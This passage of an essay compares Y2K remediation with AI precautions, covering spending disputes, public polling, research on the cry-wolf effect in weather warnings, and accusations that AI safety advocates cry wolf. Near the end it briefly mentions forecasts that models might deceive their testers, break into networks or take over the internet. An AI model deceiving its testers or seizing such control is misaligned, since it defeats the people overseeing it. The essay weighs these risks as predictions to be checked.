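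Quiggin thought organisations should repair the few systems that could not be allowed to stop, and fix the rest only if they failed. He also argues that the evidence for this policy was available in 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come that year, as many organisations began their 2000 financial year. Since no critical system had reportedly failed, Quiggin thought the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. This inference is slightly too strong, because programmers were also repairing systems before and during 1999. That year's calm is therefore as ambiguous as the calm of January 2000, except where organisations had done little to prepare.

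Thomas, who had led the accounting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, replies that late starters benefited from everyone else's efforts. Suppliers had already corrected equipment they sold around the world. In 1996 experts expected repairs to cost more than $4 per line of code by 1998, but automated tools cut that to a few pennies. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, adds that multinational companies had fixed their systems abroad, and that many countries switched to manual operation or set their clocks back. Quiggin answers that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia could have done the same. This is a fair criticism of Australia, but somebody first had to develop the tools that late starters relied on.

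Italy also prepared for the bug, but spent less than the United States. Thomas quotes figures from an international coordinating body, which divided each country's 1999 spending on the problem by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how much technology it had. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. These figures still support Quiggin's argument, because the Americans spent twice as much as the Italians and did not obviously have fewer problems when the date changed. The Americans had also started years earlier, so the full gap in spending was probably wider. However, American computers were more interconnected and therefore more expensive to repair, which weakens the comparison.

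The clearest evidence of exaggeration comes from the Senate committee, which thought the spending was justified. Much of the fear was about embedded chips, the processors inside lifts, pipelines and factory machinery. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of these chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. Thomas also admits that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell equipment and partly to get anyone to act.

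### How to tell prevention from exaggeration

A repaired computer was about as likely to work on 1 January 2000 whether or not the bug was dangerous, so the fact that it worked is weak evidence about the danger. The worked example at the start has the same problem, because withholding the model might have prevented the harm. Computers that nobody repaired give much better evidence, which is why both sides argue so much about Italy.

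Engineers could also test machines before repairing them. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down safely. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to fire. One American state left three computers unrepaired, and all three stopped when the date changed. These cases show that the fault was real, but not that it endangered civilisation or that repairing a system in advance was always cheaper.

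The dispute is partly about which computers people have in mind. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that the repairs succeeded in large organisations whose essential systems needed correct dates. Programmers who replied to him agreed that the effort elsewhere had been excessive. One had written software for medical laboratories and found faults that could have delayed urgent tests for many patients. This programmer thought the panic was probably necessary to get the money for repairs.

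Both sides might have learned more if governments had investigated the spending. According to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000), a House subcommittee concluded, without really knowing, that the federal government had not wasted its $8 billion, reasoning that private companies had spent a lot too. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government's 17-page report on the programme did not compare costs and benefits.

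Quiggin argues that nobody had a reason to question whether the repairs were needed. A manager who advised waiting would be blamed for any failure and perhaps sued, while advising a full repair carried almost no risk, since the repairs would seem to have worked if nothing failed. Anyone who takes a precaution against AI has the same incentives. If nothing goes wrong, they can take the credit, and their critics can say the precaution was unnecessary. When the precaution is withholding a model, settling the dispute would require testing that model or seeing what happened after a similar one was released.

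### What the public concluded

Americans became less worried about the bug as 2000 approached. Gallup (1999) found that the share expecting major problems fell from 34% in December 1998 to 21% in March 1999, 11% in August and 7% in mid-December. Over the same year, the share who had heard a great deal about the bug rose from 39% to 67%. In the mobile phone experiments, by contrast, precautions tended to raise worry. Gallup did not ask why people had changed their minds, but the likely reason is that they were hearing about repairs, which remove a danger, whereas withholding an AI model or advising children to make fewer calls leaves the technology unchanged.

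Most of the precautions Gallup tracked became less common too. The share of respondents who had withdrawn a large amount of cash, or planned to, fell from 31% to 21%. Stockpiling food and water was the clear exception, rising from 26% to 42%, so someone who looked only at stockpiling would have thought alarm was growing.

Three later polls asked, in different ways, whether the effort had been justified.

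| Poll | Favourable to the precautions | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 28 December 1999 | 59% called the warnings necessary precautions | 38% called them unnecessary overreactions |
| CBS News, 2 January 2000 | 63% credited the time and effort spent on repairs | 32% said the problems were not serious to begin with |
| YouGov, January 2024 | 14% said the problem was serious and effectively managed | 68% said it was exaggerated and wasted time and resources |

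The first result, in Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000), is very close to what CBS News found five days later, after the date had passed. Evidently the uneventful night did not make most people feel fooled. By 2024, YouGov found the reverse.

Some of that reversal must come from how the polls were conducted. YouGov interviewed people aged 30 and over, some of whom had been five years old in 1999, and its unfavourable answer combined two claims, that the problem was exaggerated and that the effort was wasteful. But wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large swing. One plausible explanation is that people remember the frightening predictions and the uneventful night, but never saw most of the repairs. If so, a precaution can look sensible at the time and seem like a response to a false alarm a generation later, even without new evidence.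 Still, more people in 2024 approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled the problem.

None of these polls measured whether people had become less willing to believe other warnings. Thomas complains that people now cite the bug as a reason to ignore experts on climate change, and commentators often compare the bug with fears about AI. The comparison may have made some people sceptical, or merely given those who already were a convenient example.

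### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

The best evidence on repeated warnings is about weather. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area while the warning is in effect. People in Oklahoma still take shelter, so false alarms do not always destroy trust.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested this idea in experiments he described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. They tended to react with less fear the second time. Forecasters have worried about this effect ever since, but people who become less afraid of a shock may still take shelter when warned of a tornado.

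In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with higher and lower shares of false warnings, controlling for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to the warnings, and areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways their model missed.

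*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a controlled experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. There were 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Salting cost money, but a freeze on untreated roads cost much more. A computer advised the participants, and LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often it recommended salting on nights that did not freeze.

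People made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high, though this cry-wolf effect was moderate. They also did worse when the rate was very low, presumably because a computer that almost never raises a false alarm must fail to warn of some dangerous nights. Reducing the rate slightly made no clear difference. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice.

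Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms affect what people do in real storms. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, questioned households within a month of a tornado warning. The actual share of false alarms in a county predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share did not predict protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Perhaps those who pay most attention to warnings notice more of the false ones. Trainor and colleagues also cite earlier studies of hurricanes and floods that found no cry-wolf effect.

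### Why the studies differ

Participants in the salting experiment found out every night whether the advice had been right and were penalized for each mistake, but residents of a county under a tornado warning may never find out whether the warning was right. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells the public that a warning was false, or why. They also found that people define a false alarm in very different ways. If a tornado misses the warned county but destroys a barn in the next one, the National Weather Service may record a false alarm, while the people who sheltered think they narrowly escaped.

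This may also explain the hurricane results. Someone who evacuates and then sees on television that the storm hit a town further along the coast learns that the danger was real and the forecast was only slightly wrong. By contrast, Nautilus describes the town of Carnation, where an emergency alarm kept going off when there was no emergency. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and eventually found that "nobody's coming up". It is reasonable to ignore a siren you think is broken, because its sound is no longer evidence of danger. However, none of these field studies randomly told some people the reason for a missed forecast, so the idea that explaining the miss protects trust is a plausible guess.

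Explanations given in advance may not help much. In an experiment with the same salting task, each of 164 people received the computer's advice with a mathematical justification, the advice with an explanation of why following it would give better results in the long run, the advice alone, or only a temperature forecast. Neither explanation measurably improved people's decisions or their trust. In another experiment, people who saw only a temperature forecast salted less often once the forecasts became less accurate, while people who also saw the probability of freezing salted more often, which was the right response on those nights.

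Warning less often also has drawbacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing a warning, so they issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Trainor and colleagues cite research linking trust in the National Weather Service to missed tornadoes as well as false alarms, so forecasters who hold back warnings to protect their credibility can still lose it.

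### The charge of crying wolf over AI

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, has said that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing systems that do not end the world. This could mean either that the advocates made predictions that failed or that they urged precautions against things that then did not happen.

Failed predictions of AI catastrophe are harder to find than critics suggest. One defender of the movement asked on Twitter for specific forecasts of an AI catastrophe that had proved false, and received none that qualified. The request reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic, so the search was not thorough. But neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement of 2023 gave a date for disaster. That year, Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that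 forecast wrong before 2043.

The search did turn up some premature rules. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed strict requirements for models trained with as few as 10^23 computing operations, a category it thought could pose an existential risk if badly misaligned. Meta had already published a model above that threshold, and it did no such damage. As the defender pointed out, a group can ask for a rule without predicting a catastrophe in its absence. But a legislator who had adopted this rule would have burdened companies over models that proved fairly harmless, and would have some reason to be more careful with the next proposal.

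The second accusation is weaker, because most warnings about an unlikely disaster should be followed by nothing. A precaution is worth taking when

probability of harm × cost of harm > cost of the precaution

If a harm would be a hundred times as bad as the precaution against it, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 1%. A shepherd who follows this rule perfectly could raise up to 99 false alarms for every wolf. The same arithmetic applies to the salting task. In one experiment, salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $6,000, so people should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six. On nights just above that threshold, about five out of six correct decisions to salt looked like a waste of money the next morning.

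But this defence would excuse any number of alarms. If someone warns every year of a 1% chance of disaster, no single quiet year can prove them wrong, even if the true chance is zero. The best remedy is to ask for probabilities and dates, then check their accuracy over many predictions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three people forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe in each of the next ten years. A sceptic says 0.1% a year, a worried researcher 5%, and a prophet 50%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 99% (0.999^10) on the sceptic's forecast, 60% (0.95^10) on the researcher's, and 0.1% (0.5^10) on the prophet's. Ten such years would favour the sceptic over the researcher by less than two to one, but over the prophet by about a thousand to one. The researcher should therefore lose a little credibility, but far less than the prophet.

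Warnings of human extinction are also harder to judge than tornado warnings, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Any list of past extinction warnings can therefore contain only ones that have not come true. To judge the people who make these warnings, you have to look at their smaller predictions, such as whether models will deceive their testers or learn to break into computer networks.

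Some AI warnings mix the two kinds of claim. Dario Amodei's worry about AI agents taking over the internet, for example, has a date but no probability. The salting experiments suggest that adding a probability would help people keep listening after a year without disaster. But when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, just high enough to justify salting, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who did not. A forecaster who honestly reports a 5% chance of catastrophe may likewise be believed but persuade nobody to act.

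### GPT-5 and the pace of progress

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, and many people found it less impressive than they had expected. David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, and others took the disappointment as evidence against rapid progress. Some commentators feared that the launch had undone much of the work of persuading policymakers to prepare for very powerful AI.

OpenAI had built up expectations for GPT-5, and the model did not meet them. No precaution was involved, and no warning had failed in the ordinary sense. Anyone who had predicted an enormous advance was wrong and should have become less confident about the speed of progress. But one launch is a small sample of the industry's work, and a disappointing model is almost no evidence about whether people could control a much better one.

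The launch's effect on policy is also uncertain, because Sacks was already hostile to many warnings about AI and may have welcomed a reason to dismiss them. There is no sign of a lasting effect on public opinion. YouGov's poll results on AI and extinction were almost the same a few weeks before the launch and the following spring, though they would not show a brief dip in between.
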